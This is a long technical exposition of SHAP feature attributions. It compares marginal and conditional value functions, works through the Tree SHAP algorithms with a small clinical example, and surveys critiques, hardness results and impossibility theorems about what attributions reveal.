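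Rozenfeld uses a causal argument against the conditional version. He shows that, for two features, the conditional SHAP value is the average of the values from two causal models, one in which the first feature drives the second and one in which the second drives the first. He calls the method fundamentally flawed because it infers causation from correlation. This is a good reason not to read conditional values as causal effects. It is a weaker objection to reading them as measures of the information a feature provides, since age can help predict creatinine whatever the causal relationship between them.

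### Patients who could not exist

The marginal expectation is also flawed, because many of its hybrids are impossible. Suppose a model's inputs include a diagnosis of anaemia and the haematocrit (the share of the blood that consists of red cells). Overwriting the diagnosis in a healthy person's record produces a patient with anaemia and a normal haematocrit. A record that holds height, weight and body mass index (BMI) will yield hybrids whose BMI does not match their height and weight. Rozenfeld's example is a person under 16 with a driver's licence. The model still returns a prediction for each hybrid, but its training data contained no such patients and so did not constrain its output. SHAP values average over these predictions.

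Frye, de Mijolla and colleagues (2020), in *Shapley explainability on the data manifold*, compared marginal and conditional filling on an artificial task where they knew the right answer. They generated 10,000 records with 20 features. In 99% of the records, all 20 features were noisy readings of the same hidden value, either 0 or 1. In the rest, the first five features followed the opposite value, and a model learned to detect these outliers with perfect accuracy. A correct explanation should give the five mismatched features the most credit. With marginal filling, a quarter of the explanations failed to do this when there was very little noise, and two thirds failed at the highest noise level. Conditional filling failed far less often.

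The marginal method failed because mixing two ordinary records often created an outlier. This task is close to a worst case for marginal filling because the model is designed to react to unusual combinations. A mortality model may react less to them, but its developers would have to check.

Frye and colleagues also argue, more basically, that marginal SHAP can explain two models differently even when they make the same prediction for every real patient. In the example of Janzing and colleagues, this would happen with a second model that outputs x<sub>2</sub> instead of x<sub>1</sub>. Marginal SHAP gives all the credit to x<sub>1</sub> for one model and to x<sub>2</sub> for the other, while conditional SHAP explains both identically. Which version is better here depends on whether the reader wants to know about the formula inside the model or the information behind its predictions. Relying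 on unrealistic inputs also leaves explanations open to manipulation, because somebody can change a model's behaviour on such inputs without affecting its predictions for real patients.

### The difficulty of staying within the data

Conditional filling avoids creating impossible patients, but it requires knowing how the absent features vary among patients who share the known ones. One way to estimate this is to look up matching patients in the training data. Sundararajan and Najmi show that this can fail badly with continuous measurements. If no other patient has exactly the same value on any feature, such as blood pressure or BMI, the only match is the patient in question. The first feature added then receives all the credit, and averaging over the orders gives every feature an equal share, regardless of the model. They note that adding a tiny amount of noise to their diabetes data would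 have this effect. Accepting near matches helps, but their results changed with the definition of "near", and they found no clear way to choose one.

Aas and colleagues instead offer several ways to estimate the absent values from the known ones. One assumes that the features follow a multivariate normal distribution. Another takes the absent values from training patients, giving more weight to those whose known features are closer to those of the patient in question. Frye and colleagues train a second model to generate plausible values. *Computing Conditional Shapley Values Using Tabular Foundation Models* (2026) uses large models already trained to make predictions from tables. Each of these methods adds a statistical model to the one being explained, and errors in the added model end up in the explanation.

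Duplicate features would remain a problem even with a perfect estimate. Kumar and colleagues show that adding a redundant feature changes every feature's conditional SHAP value. Suppose the hospital's records also contain a column for "born more than 70 years ago", which always agrees with the age column. Creatinine now comes first in a third of the orders and after at least one of the age columns in the other two thirds, so its SHAP value rises from 0.414 to 0.419. Each age column gets 0.090, about half of what age had before, although the model and the patients are the same. *Why Is SHAP Not a Reliable Standalone Explanation Framework for Malware Detection?* (2026) reports the same dilution in real data. Adding redundant features moved credit away from the features that the detectors used, although the detectors and their accuracy stayed the same.

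Kumar and colleagues call the choice between conditional and marginal expectations a "catch-22". Using the conditional expectation requires modeling how all the features relate and deciding which ones count as separate players in the game. Using the marginal expectation makes the results depend on how the model behaves on inputs unlike its training data. They conclude that neither makes Shapley values a sound general measure of a feature's importance.

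### True to the model or true to the data

Chen, Janizek and colleagues (2020) reply in *True to the Model or True to the Data?* that the marginal and conditional versions are each right for a different question. Lundberg and Lee co-wrote the paper, so it also revises their 2017 position, in which the marginal expectation was only an approximation to the conditional one.

Chen and colleagues illustrate the difference between marginal and conditional SHAP with a linear model of five-year mortality, fitted to survey data on 25,535 Americans. The model used age, income, systolic blood pressure and waist circumference, but not BMI. Marginal SHAP gave BMI no credit, while conditional SHAP gave it some because BMI is correlated with features that the model does use. The other features got less credit as a result. Giving credit to an unused feature troubled Sundararajan and Najmi, but Chen and colleagues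 consider it useful here because it could expose a model that relies on a forbidden feature through substitutes. They concede that a plain correlation analysis could also find the substitutes.

Chen and colleagues then tested each version on a task meant to suit it. For the marginal version, they used a model that predicts whether borrowers will default. They ranked each applicant's features by each version's SHAP values and reset them to the average one at a time. The predicted log-odds of default fell much faster with the marginal ranking. This result was almost guaranteed, because in a linear model the marginal SHAP value is exactly how much resetting a feature changes the log-odds.

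The other task used real measurements of gene activity from leukaemia patients. They chose 40 of 1,000 genes at random and simulated a drug response that depended only on those 40. They then fitted a type of regression that tends to keep one gene from a correlated group and drop the rest. Conditional SHAP ranked more of the 40 genes near the top, because it gave credit to relevant genes that the regression had dropped. But marginal SHAP did about as well once they switched to a regression that spreads its coefficients over correlated genes. Fitting that regression took seconds, while the conditional calculation took six hours. If the aim is to learn about the data, it may be easier to change the model than to compute conditional SHAP values.

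Frye and colleagues provide some evidence that conditional values describe the data. They trained 1,024 random forests to predict whether people had taken LSD, one for every combination of ten features, and calculated how much accuracy each feature added on average. These averages agreed with the conditional SHAP values of a single forest that used all ten features.

For a clinical risk model, the marginal version is better for finding which inputs drive the score, such as whether a faulty laboratory feed is affecting predictions. A developer who uses it should check how many of the hybrids are plausible patients. The conditional version suits questions about what can be inferred from a measurement, such as whether the score carries information about a patient's ethnicity even though ethnicity is not an input.

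### Reporting the choice

Clinical papers give contradictory advice on which version of SHAP to use when features are correlated. *Beyond Binary Cutoffs*, a study of suspected urinary stones, prefers the interventional version, while *Contextual Semantic Pattern Recognition for Mental Health Monitoring Using ClinicalBERT Transformers* recommends the conditional version.

The label alone doesn't show what a study calculated either. The urinary stone study describes replacing one feature at a time with values from 100 background patients while keeping the others at their observed values. This measures only what a feature adds when it is included last. In the 100-patient example, it would give creatinine 0.50 and age 0.30, which total 0.80 instead of the required 0.60.

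*Local Additive Feature Attribution* proposes a ten-item checklist for studies that report attributions, and illustrates it with a model of credit risk.

| What to report | Credit-risk example |
|---|---|
| 1. The model and the output to be explained | boosted trees; probability of default for one applicant |
| 2. What counts as a feature | the 14 columns of the dataset |
| 3. Reference data | 1,000 records from the training data |
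| 4. Value function | marginal |
| 5. How the calculation covers the sets of features | exact Tree SHAP |
| 6. Which mathematical properties hold | local accuracy, consistency and five others |
| 7. Approximation error and randomness | none, because the calculation is exact |
| 8. Sanity checks | the explanations change when the model's parameters are random |
| 9. Measures of faithfulness and stability | a faithfulness error of 0.012 |
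| 10. Known failures that may apply | income and debt-to-income ratio have a correlation of 0.71 |

The example omits the stability measure that item 9 of the checklist calls for. Items 3 and 4 resolve most of the ambiguity about absent features, and a clinical paper could cover both in one sentence. For tree models on tabular data, the survey recommends marginal values by default, with a discussion of conditional values where features are structurally linked, as when one column is calculated from another. The survey presents the checklist as a proposal, not an agreed standard.

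## How Tree SHAP computes the values

Kernel SHAP relies on a sample of feature sets, so it is slow for models with many features and its answers vary from run to run. In *Explainable AI for Trees*, Lundberg, Erion and colleagues (2019) calculated that using sampling to explain a kidney disease model's predictions with little noise would have taken almost two days of processor time. The model had 333 features, and dividing credit among pairs of them would have taken more than three years. Tree SHAP needs no sampling because it works directly from the forks and leaves of the trees. Its path-dependent form, which fills in absent features from patient counts stored in the trees, first appeared in *Consistent feature attribution for tree ensembles* (2017). A later form uses background data instead.

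### The slow method

A trained tree stores the number of training patients who reached each fork and each leaf. These counts are enough to define v(S), the prediction from the features in S alone. The calculation runs from the first fork (the root) to the leaves. At each fork, it follows the patient's own branch if S includes the feature tested there. Otherwise, it follows both branches and averages the results, weighting each branch by its share of the training patients who reached that fork.

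Suppose a tree fitted to the 100 patients in the earlier example splits on creatinine first. The 50 patients with normal creatinine go to a leaf that predicts 0. The other 50 go to a fork on age, which sends the 40 patients over 70 to a leaf that predicts 1 and the 10 younger ones to a leaf that predicts 0. For a patient over 70 with raised creatinine, the four sets give:

| Known | Calculation | v(S) |
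|---|---|---|
| nothing | 50/100 × 40/50 | 0.400 |
| creatinine | 40/50 | 0.800 |
| age | 50/100 × 1 + 50/100 × 0 | 0.500 |
| both | the patient's own leaf | 1 |

Creatinine adds 0.400 when it comes first and 0.500 when it comes second, so its SHAP value is the average, 0.450. Age adds 0.100 when it comes first and 0.200 when it comes second, so its SHAP value is 0.150.

The software can explain each tree separately and add the results, because the Shapley values for a sum of trees are the sums of the values for each tree. Calculating the values directly from every set of features is slow when there are many features, because M features form 2<sup>M</sup> sets, and each set may require a visit to every leaf of every tree. With T trees and at most L leaves in each, this takes O(TLM·2<sup>M</sup>) time, which means that the time grows no faster than in proportion to the expression in brackets,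 ignoring constant factors. In 2018, Lundberg and colleagues gave the time as O(TL·2<sup>M</sup>), and they later added the factor M for the number of features that need a value.

### Handling all the sets together

The fast algorithm goes through each tree once. At each leaf, it works out how much all possible sets of features together contribute to each feature's credit. Lundberg, Erion and colleagues describe the algorithm in full in their 2020 journal paper, *From Local Explanations to Global Understanding with Explainable AI for Trees*.

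For every feature on the path to a leaf, the algorithm keeps two fractions. The fraction z is the share of training patients who took this branch at the fork, which is how much of the average flows down the branch when the feature is absent from S. The fraction o applies when the feature is in S. It is 1 if the patient being explained takes this branch and 0 if not. A leaf that predicts p then adds

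w × (o<sub>i</sub> − z<sub>i</sub>) × p

to the SHAP value of feature i. The bracket is the change when feature i goes from absent to known. The weight w covers the other features on the path: it is the fraction of the average that reaches the leaf, summed over every set of those features with the Shapley weights.

In the example, only the leaf for older patients with raised creatinine predicts a nonzero value. On the path to it, z is 0.5 for creatinine and 0.8 for age, and o is 1 for both. When the algorithm credits creatinine, age is absent in half of the orders and known in the other half, so w = (0.8 + 1)/2 = 0.9. The credit is 0.9 × (1 − 0.5) × 1 = 0.450. For age, w = (0.5 + 1)/2 = 0.75, and the credit is 0.75 × (1 − 0.8) × 1 = 0.150. Both credits match the slow method's results.

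On longer paths the algorithm must also keep track of the sizes of the sets. Suppose the path has a third fork, on blood pressure, where half of the patients take the same branch as this one (z = 0.5). The other features besides creatinine are now age and blood pressure, and the sets they form have different Shapley weights:

| Other features known | Fraction reaching the leaf | Shapley weight |
|---|---|---|
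| neither | 0.8 × 0.5 = 0.4 | 1/3 |
| age only | 0.5 | 1/6 |
| blood pressure only | 0.8 | 1/6 |
| both | 1 | 1/3 |

The weighted sum is w = 0.683. If the algorithm kept only one running total for all the sets, it could not weight them differently afterwards. Equal weights would give 0.675. The Banzhaf value, another game-theory method for assigning shares, uses equal weights, and its shares do not generally add up to the prediction.

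The algorithm therefore keeps one total per set size, and a procedure named EXTEND updates the totals at each fork. Each set recorded so far produces two new ones. One leaves out the feature tested at the fork and stays the same size, and EXTEND multiplies its share by z. The other adds the feature and is one larger, and EXTEND multiplies its share by o. EXTEND also adjusts the Shapley weights, which depend on the number of features met so far. On a branch the patient does not take, o is 0, so only the sets without the feature continue.

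UNWIND reverses EXTEND. The algorithm needs it when a path tests one feature twice, for example by checking whether the patient is over 50 and later over 70. Age is still a single feature, so the algorithm removes the first entry, combines its fractions with those of the new fork and enters the result. The algorithm also uses UNWIND at a leaf to remove each feature in turn, because w must cover only the other features. It can remove features in any order, so it can take out one near the root without redoing the steps for those below it.

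Lundberg and colleagues checked the released code against the slow method on thousands of random models with fewer than 15 features.

### Comparing the patient with others

The second form of Tree SHAP computes marginal SHAP values by comparing the patient with one background patient at a time.

The algorithm takes both patients through the tree together. Where both go the same way at a fork, it follows that branch. Where they part, it follows each branch in turn and notes whose value it used for the feature. If the same feature comes up again further down, it keeps to that person's value. Let V be the number of features on which the two have parted by the time the algorithm reaches a leaf, and U the number of these for which it used the patient's value. If the leaf predicts p, each of those U features gains

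p × (U − 1)! (V − U)! / V!

and each feature with the background patient's value loses

p × U! (V − U − 1)! / V!

Suppose a background patient is 60 and has normal creatinine. This patient and the patient being explained fall on opposite sides of both splits in the example tree. The only leaf that predicts 1 has U = V = 2, so it adds 1! × 0!/2! = 1/2 to each feature's value. Averaging over all 100 background patients gives 0.400 for creatinine and 0.200 for age, the same values as in the earlier marginal calculation.

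In the 2019 version of their paper, Lundberg and colleagues introduced this form mainly to explain a model's errors instead of its predictions. The error is a curved function of the tree output, and there is no simple way to carry SHAP values exactly through such a function, so they combined the one-at-a-time comparisons with an approximation from their method for neural networks. The function that converts log-odds to probability is also curved. Tree SHAP can therefore be exact in log-odds for a boosted model that adds up log-odds, but a chart of the same model's SHAP values in percentage points relies on an approximation.

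### The costs compared

D is the depth of the deepest tree, and R is the number of background patients. The last column gives rough figures for the 1,000-tree model mentioned earlier, with 100 features and trees ten forks deep.

| Method | Cost | Approximate steps per prediction |
|---|---|---|
| Slow method | O(TLM·2<sup>M</sup>) | 10<sup>38</sup> |
| Path-dependent Tree SHAP | O(TLD²) | 100 million |
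| Tree SHAP with 200 background patients | O(TRL) | 200 million |

The D² comes from the leaves, where the algorithm may have to unwind D features and each UNWIND takes up to D steps. With background data, the work at each fork is constant, but the algorithm must repeat it for every background patient. The journal paper also gives a higher running time for this form, O(TLDN), where N, like R, is the number of background patients, but its derivation supports O(TRL).

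The bookkeeping reduces the work by far less than the figure of 10<sup>38</sup> suggests. A path ten forks deep contains at most ten features, so a program that listed the sets separately for each leaf would need at most 2<sup>10</sup> sets per leaf. That would take on the order of ten billion steps, about a hundred times as many as Tree SHAP. A hundredfold reduction is useful to a hospital that wants to explain every prediction in a large database, but it matters little for one patient.

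### The Saabas method

Lundberg and colleagues knew of only one earlier method, an unpublished one by Saabas, that divides the credit for a single prediction by following a tree. Saabas's method follows the patient from the root to a leaf and credits each change in the average prediction to the feature tested at that fork. In the creatinine-first tree, the average goes from 0.4 to 0.8 and then to 1, so creatinine gets 0.4 and age gets 0.2. This is the Shapley calculation done for only one order of the features, the order in which the tree tests them.

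Using a single order can give too much credit to features near the leaves. Consider a tree that predicts 1 only for patients who have all of five independent symptoms, each present in half of patients. The average prediction is 1/32 at the root and doubles at every split on the path to the leaf that predicts 1. The first symptom gets 1/32 and the last gets 1/2, sixteen times as much, although all five affect the model's output equally. Lundberg and colleagues find this especially worrying because training usually puts the most useful features near the root.

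The Saabas method also violates consistency. The toy tree gives a score of 80 for fever and cough together and splits on fever first, so the method credits fever with 20 points and cough with 40. Suppose a cough now always adds another 10 points, and the new tree splits on cough first. The average score is now 25, and it rises to 50 once the cough is known and to 90 once the fever is also known. Cough's credit falls from 40 to 25, although cough now adds more in every case. Its SHAP value rises from 30 to 35.

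Averaging over many trees reduces the problem. Lundberg and colleagues prove that Saabas values equal SHAP values in an infinite collection of fully grown random trees with yes-or-no features, because every order of forks then occurs equally often. Real forests and boosted models don't meet these conditions, but in the tests Lundberg and colleagues ran, Saabas values came closer to the Shapley values as the number of trees grew.

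The Saabas method credits only features on the patient's own path, which may appeal to clinicians. SHAP can credit features from parts of the model that the patient never reaches. Amoukou, Salaün and Brunel (2021), in *Accurate Shapley Values for explaining tree-based models*, describe a model that uses two features when a fifth is negative and two others when it is positive. When the fifth feature is negative, SHAP still credits the pair that played no part in the prediction, because some of the orders reveal that pair before the fifth feature, when either half of the model might still apply. Amoukou and colleagues conclude that SHAP values are not truly local explanations.

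### Two trees that make the same predictions

The order of the forks affects path-dependent Tree SHAP as well. A tree for the 100 patients could equally split on age first. The 30 younger patients then go to a leaf that predicts 0. The 70 older ones go to a fork on creatinine, which sends 40 to a leaf that predicts 1 and 30 to a leaf that predicts 0. Every patient gets the same prediction as before, but the values of v(S) change:

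| Known | Calculation in the age-first tree | v(S) |
|---|---|---|
| nothing | 70/100 × 40/70 | 0.400 |
| creatinine | 70/100 × 1 + 30/100 × 0 | 0.700 |
| age | 40/70 | 0.571 |
| both | the patient's own leaf | 1 |

Creatinine now adds 0.300 when it comes first and 0.429 when it comes second, an average of 0.364. Age adds 0.171 when it comes first and 0.300 when it comes second, an average of 0.236.

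| Method | Creatinine-first tree | Age-first tree |
|---|---|---|
| Saabas | creatinine 0.400, age 0.200 | creatinine 0.429, age 0.171 |
| Path-dependent Tree SHAP | creatinine 0.450, age 0.150 | creatinine 0.364, age 0.236 |
| Tree SHAP with background data | creatinine 0.400, age 0.200 | creatinine 0.400, age 0.200 |

In this example, path-dependent Tree SHAP changes more between the two trees than the method it was meant to replace.

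The change comes from how the algorithm uses the counts. When the feature at the root is known, the algorithm follows one branch and uses only the counts of patients there, so the result reflects the link between the two features. When only the lower feature is known, the algorithm still weights the branches at the root by the whole population. In the creatinine-first tree, v(S) is therefore the conditional expectation, 0.800, for creatinine alone and the marginal expectation, 0.500, for age alone. In the age-first tree, v(S) is the conditional expectation for age alone and the marginal expectation for creatinine alone. Path-dependent values thus mix the two ways of filling in absent features, and the mixture depends on the layout of the tree.

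This does not violate the consistency theorem, which concerns v and not the model's predictions. But a reader would reasonably expect creatinine's credit not to fall by a fifth when the tree is rebuilt and every prediction stays the same.

Filom, Miroshnikov and colleagues (2023), in *On marginal feature attributions of tree-based models*, state the objection formally. An attribution method is implementation-invariant if it gives the same explanations for any two models that always give the same output. To show that path-dependent Tree SHAP lacks this property, Filom and colleagues construct two trees that compute the same function of two features but start with different forks. For at least 27% of the data, the method ranks the two features in one order for the first tree and in the opposite order for the second. They chose the numbers so that the usual criteria for picking a fork rate the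 two trees almost equally, so small changes in the training data could decide which tree the software builds. More data would not remove the discrepancy, because path-dependent values generally converge to neither the conditional nor the marginal values, although they agree with the marginal values if the features are independent.

Amoukou and colleagues measured how far path-dependent Tree SHAP's estimates were from the true conditional SHAP values. They simulated 10,000 records with five features, each pair with a correlation of 0.7, and trained a random forest on them. Because they had generated the data, they could compute the true values. On 1,000 new records, Tree SHAP's relative error averaged about 66% per feature (3.31 in total over the five features). Their own method, which counts the training records that match each leaf on the known features, averaged about 18% (0.90 in total).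 Tree SHAP did well when the features were independent and got worse as the correlation rose.

The better estimates took longer to compute: 64 seconds instead of 3.3 to explain 1,000 predictions on census data with 12 features. They also count as better only if the conditional values are the right target.

Software often splits a categorical variable, such as type of admission, into several yes-or-no columns, and analysts usually add up the columns' SHAP values. Amoukou and colleagues warn that this total generally differs from the SHAP value of the original variable, and in a simulated example it often had the opposite sign. They recommend treating the columns as a single player in the game.

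In *Exact Shapley Values for Local and Model-True Explanations of Decision Tree Ensembles*, Campbell, Roder and colleagues (2021) agree that Shapley values for one model are "far from unique". They propose leaving a tree out when it splits on an absent feature, instead of averaging its branches. Filom and colleagues show that the results still depend on the layout of the trees.

### The background-data version

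The best reply to this objection is to use background data. The marginal expectation depends only on the model's outputs, so two trees that compute the same function always get the same SHAP values from the same background patients. Lundberg and colleagues moved towards this position. In 2019 they called the path-dependent form the main algorithm, used it by default and said that it computed SHAP values exactly. In the journal paper they took the marginal expectation as the target and described the path-dependent rule as an approximation to it. The path-dependent algorithm is exact in the sense that it applies this rule without adding further error.

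By the time Filom and colleagues wrote, the software's default setting was "interventional", meaning marginal values. Readers who know only that a study used TreeExplainer therefore can't tell which values it computed, especially since the program can also run without background data by using the counts in the trees. Authors need to report the setting and the software version.

Using background data can create implausible hybrid patients, and it introduces sampling error into the values. Doubling the size of the background sample typically halves the variance of this error, but it also doubles the running time. Lundberg and colleagues used 200 background patients in their experiments, and Filom and colleagues report that the software's documentation recommends between 100 and 1,000.

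### Limits on exact calculation

In *On the Tractability of SHAP Explanations*, Van den Broeck, Lykov and colleagues (2020) prove that almost certainly no algorithm can compute the conditional SHAP values required by the 2017 definition both quickly and exactly for trees in general. They study when SHAP values can be computed in polynomial time, meaning that the running time grows no faster than some fixed power of the size of the problem. The hard cases are "#P-hard", which means at least as hard as counting the solutions to a large class of puzzles, and nobody knows a polynomial-time method for such counting problems.

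| Assumption about the features | Model | Difficulty of exact SHAP values |
|---|---|---|
| independent | linear regression, trees, forests, sums of trees | polynomial time |
| independent | logistic regression, many neural networks | #P-hard |
| distributed as in the training data | even models that depend on one feature | #P-hard |

For independent features, Van den Broeck and colleagues prove that computing SHAP values is exactly as hard as computing the model's average output. The average is easy to compute for a tree because each patient ends up in only one leaf and, under independence, the probability of reaching a leaf is a product of per-feature probabilities. For logistic regression, SHAP values are hard to compute for the predicted probabilities but easy for the log-odds, which are linear in the features.

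The last row of the table applies to Tree SHAP. The training data contain a limited number of patients, so the average output is easy to compute. But the conditional expectation requires a separate average over the matching patients for each set of known features, and no general shortcut combines these sets. Van den Broeck and colleagues conclude that Tree SHAP "cannot be fixed" to compute these values exactly in polynomial time.

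This hardness result is consistent with the speed of the published algorithms because they compute something else. Path-dependent Tree SHAP is exact for its own rule, and the background-data form is exact for the chosen background patients, but neither gives the conditional values of the 2017 definition. The result also concerns how computing time grows in the worst case. A reader can do the conditional calculation by hand for a model with two features, like the one in the example with 100 patients.

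### The benchmark and the user study

Lundberg and colleagues also tested whether Tree SHAP gives better explanations than other methods. In the 2019 version, they scored eight methods on 21 metrics, using single trees, random forests and boosted trees trained on kidney disease data and two artificial datasets. TreeExplainer performed best overall.

Eighteen of the metrics work by hiding features. They consist of six tests, each run with three ways of hiding features. In one test, the researchers keep the features with the most positive attributions, hide the others and record the model's output. They repeat this for eleven fractions of features. If the attribution method is good, the output should be high even when they keep few features. Other tests keep the features with the most negative attributions, remove features instead of keeping them, or rank features by the size of their attributions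 and measure the model's accuracy.

| Metric | Number | Connection with SHAP |
|---|---|---|
| running time | 1 | none |
| local accuracy | 1 | SHAP has this property by definition |
| guarantee of consistency | 1 | SHAP has it by theorem, so there was nothing to measure |
| hidden features set to their averages | 6 | the same as marginal filling if the model is linear |
| hidden features drawn from random training patients | 6 | the same as marginal filling |
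| hidden features estimated from correlations with the others | 6 | closer to conditional filling |

At least eight of the 21 metrics (the two properties and the six tests with randomly drawn values) therefore share SHAP's assumptions. The six tests that use averages make similar assumptions. The metrics that estimate hidden features from correlations are a more independent check on marginal SHAP, since they avoid combinations of values that no patient could have. Lundberg and colleagues cautioned that methods also score better on these metrics for crediting correlated features. The journal paper left these metrics out and reported 15 metrics and ten methods, and TreeExplainer still ranked first.

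Shapley values may not be the best choice even for tests of this kind. Li, Yu and Low (2026), in *TreeGrad-Ranker*, rank features by directly searching for a set that keeps a tree's prediction high while the remaining features give a low one. Their rankings did significantly better than those from Shapley values and related methods on two standard tests, which add features from the top or bottom of a ranking and record the output. They also prove a limit for all attributions that add up across models, as SHAP values do. With more than three features, there are always pairs of feature sets for which such attributions are no better than a guess at showing which set better separates high from low predictions. SHAP's success in the benchmark is therefore evidence that it beats the methods tested in 2019, but not that Shapley values are the best way to find influential features.

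The user study extended the sickness-score task from the 2017 paper. Lundberg and colleagues recruited 33 English speakers in the United States, again through Amazon Mechanical Turk, and showed them four versions of the score. Fever and cough were worth 2 points each in every version, and headache was worth nothing. One version had no other rule, and the other three each added 6 points under a different condition, which was having both fever and cough, having at least one of them, or having exactly one. Participants divided the score among the three symptoms for three patients per version, 12 cases in all. The methods based on Shapley values matched the consensus answer in all 12, while the Saabas method differed clearly in several.

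These cases were a fair test of the Saabas method, but they were easy for SHAP, as the 2017 task was, because fever and cough have identical roles in all four versions. The symptoms were also independent, so the study could not show where path-dependent, conditional and marginal values disagree.

### Faster algorithms

Tree SHAP can still be slow for companies and hospitals with millions of records. *Fast TreeSHAP* (Yang, 2021) presents two faster versions of the path-dependent algorithm, developed at LinkedIn. The first ran 1.5 times as fast as the original with the same memory. The second ran 2.5 times as fast by doing some of the slow steps in advance and storing the results, which took slightly more memory. It can reuse those results, so it suits a model whose predictions have to be explained repeatedly for new cases.

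*Linear TreeShap* (2022) reduces the running time from O(TLD²) to O(TLD). Like the original algorithm, it keeps a separate total for each set size, but it stores these totals as the coefficients of a polynomial, where the coefficient of y<sup>k</sup> is the total for sets with k known features. Li and colleagues explain that this lets the algorithm add up the polynomials of many leaves before applying the Shapley weights to the sum. The original algorithm applies the weights separately at every leaf.

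The faster method's formula is exact, but Li and colleagues found that one step greatly magnifies rounding errors. In their tests, its numerical error was up to 10<sup>15</sup> times that of their own equally efficient algorithm, TreeGrad-Shap. Ordinary computer arithmetic keeps about 16 significant digits, so an error of that size could affect even the first digits of a SHAP value.

Filom and colleagues sped up the computation of marginal SHAP values for CatBoost, a boosting program that applies the same test at every fork on a level. A CatBoost tree with six levels therefore uses at most six features, and its leaves divide the patients into a regular grid. The patient counts at these leaves include all the information needed to compute marginal SHAP values. The algorithm computes the values for every leaf in advance and then looks them up, which takes O(T log L) time per patient for T trees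 with up to L leaves each. It uses the whole training set as background data, so the results do not depend on a small background sample. XGBoost and LightGBM, which are also boosting programs, build less regular trees whose counts generally lack some of the necessary information, so their users still need background data to get marginal values.

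## What a SHAP value reveals about the model

Even a SHAP value computed without error is easy to misread. Suppose a risk model's prediction for one patient includes a SHAP value of +0.6 for body mass index (BMI). The predicted risk would not necessarily rise if the patient gained weight, though a clinician might conclude that it would. Similarly, a value of 0 would not necessarily mean that the model ignores BMI, though it is natural to read it that way. Both mistakes are possible even with a very simple model.

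### A U-shaped effect of body mass index

In an invented model, BMI adds 0.0125 × (BMI − 26)² to the log-odds of death, so the predicted risk is lowest at a BMI of 26 and higher for thinner and heavier patients. The model is additive, which means that each feature makes its own contribution regardless of the others. For such models, as Günther, Szabados and colleagues (2025) note in *When Are Local Post-hoc Explanations Informative?*, the marginal SHAP value of feature j is

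φ<sub>j</sub> = g<sub>j</sub>(x<sub>j</sub>) − E[ g<sub>j</sub>(X<sub>j</sub>) ]

where g<sub>j</sub>(x<sub>j</sub>) is the feature's contribution at the patient's own value and the second term is its average contribution over the background data. With the background patients below, BMI contributes 0.2 on average.

| BMI | Share of background patients | Contribution to log-odds | SHAP value | Change in log-odds if BMI rises by 1 |
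|---|---|---|---|---|
| 18 | 5% | 0.8 | +0.6 | −0.19 |
| 22 | 30% | 0.2 | 0 | −0.09 |
| 26 | 30% | 0 | −0.2 | +0.01 |
| 30 | 30% | 0.2 | 0 | +0.11 |
| 34 | 5% | 0.8 | +0.6 | +0.21 |

The thinnest and heaviest patients have the same SHAP value for BMI, but gaining weight would lower the predicted risk for the thinnest and raise it for the heaviest. A patient with a BMI of 30 has a SHAP value of 0 because BMI contributes exactly the average amount at that level. The model still uses this patient's BMI, since raising it to 34 would multiply the predicted odds of death by 1.8.

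A SHAP value therefore gives the height of the curve relative to its average, not its slope. In an additive model, the effect of changing a feature is the difference between its SHAP values before and after the change. When BMI rises from 18 to 22, its SHAP value falls from +0.6 to 0, and the predicted log-odds fall by exactly 0.6.

### No better than guessing

Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022) prove a general result about this problem in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution*. Their theorems cover every attribution method that is complete (another term for locally accurate) and linear. A method is linear if, in an additive model, it gives each feature the same attribution it would give if that feature's own contribution were the whole model. Marginal SHAP values meet both conditions. Conditional values generally fail linearity when features are dependent, because they can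 credit a feature that the model never uses.

For any additive model, only the formula above meets both conditions. A patient's attribution therefore depends on the average contribution, which reflects what the model adds for very different patients. Suppose a retrained version of the BMI model adds 2.8 instead of 0.8 at a BMI of 18 and is otherwise unchanged. The average contribution rises from 0.2 to 0.3, so the SHAP value at a BMI of 30 falls from 0 to −0.1, although the model's contribution at that BMI has not changed.

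Bilodeau and colleagues prove that such distant adjustments can give a feature any SHAP value, whatever the model does near the patient. For example, a model whose output rises with BMI near 30 and one whose output falls there can give BMI the same SHAP value. The proof requires a continuous feature, some background patients outside the neighbourhood of interest, and a class of models flexible enough to combine any local behaviour with straight-line pieces elsewhere. Moderately sized neural networks are flexible enough, but tree models are not strictly covered because their output changes in steps.

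The main theorem treats reading an attribution like a diagnostic test. A reader sees only the attributions and must decide between two possibilities, for example that the output rises or falls with the feature. Sensitivity and specificity are the reader's success rates under the two possibilities, each taken for the least favourable model. The theorem states that

specificity ≤ 1 − sensitivity

Flipping a coin gives 50% sensitivity and 50% specificity, and always giving the same answer gives 100% on one and 0% on the other. No rule for reading the attributions can guarantee a better combination.

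The theorem applies to two common tasks. One, known as recourse, is deciding whether to raise or lower a feature to get a better prediction. The other is checking whether the output responds at all to a feature such as a watermark on an X-ray. Bilodeau and colleagues cite a study of eligibility criteria for cancer trials, in which the investigators took Shapley values near zero to mean that a criterion had no effect on the hazard ratio for survival, an inference the theorem does not support.

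A rule that works well in practice could still fail to hold for every possible model because of a few odd ones, so Bilodeau and colleagues also looked at average performance. For a family of simple one-feature curves, ax<sup>n</sup> − x with a drawn at random, they prove that the sign of the attribution disagrees with the slope at the chosen point at least a quarter of the time.

They also trained ten neural networks on each of eight datasets, five of tables and three of images. For 20 cases per network, they moved individual features up and down by as much as 10% of their range and checked whether the attributions had indicated how the model would respond. SHAP performed close to chance in almost every experiment. On the tables, LIME and the gradient, which is the model's slope at that case, sometimes did much better. These results are strong evidence against using SHAP to predict the effect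 of small changes in a neural network's inputs. They are weaker evidence about larger changes or about boosted trees, which the experiments did not include.

### Running the model again

Bilodeau and colleagues recommend changing the feature and running the model again. For the patient with a BMI of 30, running it at 29 and 31 would show that the predicted risk rises with BMI.

They also work out how many runs are enough to detect whether a model responds to a feature, provided its output cannot change faster than some known rate L. If a response of at least ε occurs somewhere within a distance δ of the patient's value, n randomly placed runs detect it with probability

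1 − (1 − 2ε / (Lδ))<sup>n</sup>

and never raise a false alarm. With L = 1, a response of 1% and a range of 5%, five runs give a probability of 92%. Checking ten features jointly under the same assumptions takes about 20,000 runs, because the cost grows exponentially with the number of features.

This guarantee does not cover tree models, because their output can jump at a threshold. But the thresholds are stored in the trees, so a program can compute the patient's entire BMI curve exactly by running the model once between each pair of neighbouring BMI thresholds. Like marginal SHAP values, the curve may rely on implausible records, and it describes the model's output, not how weight gain would affect the patient.

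### Irrelevant features with higher scores

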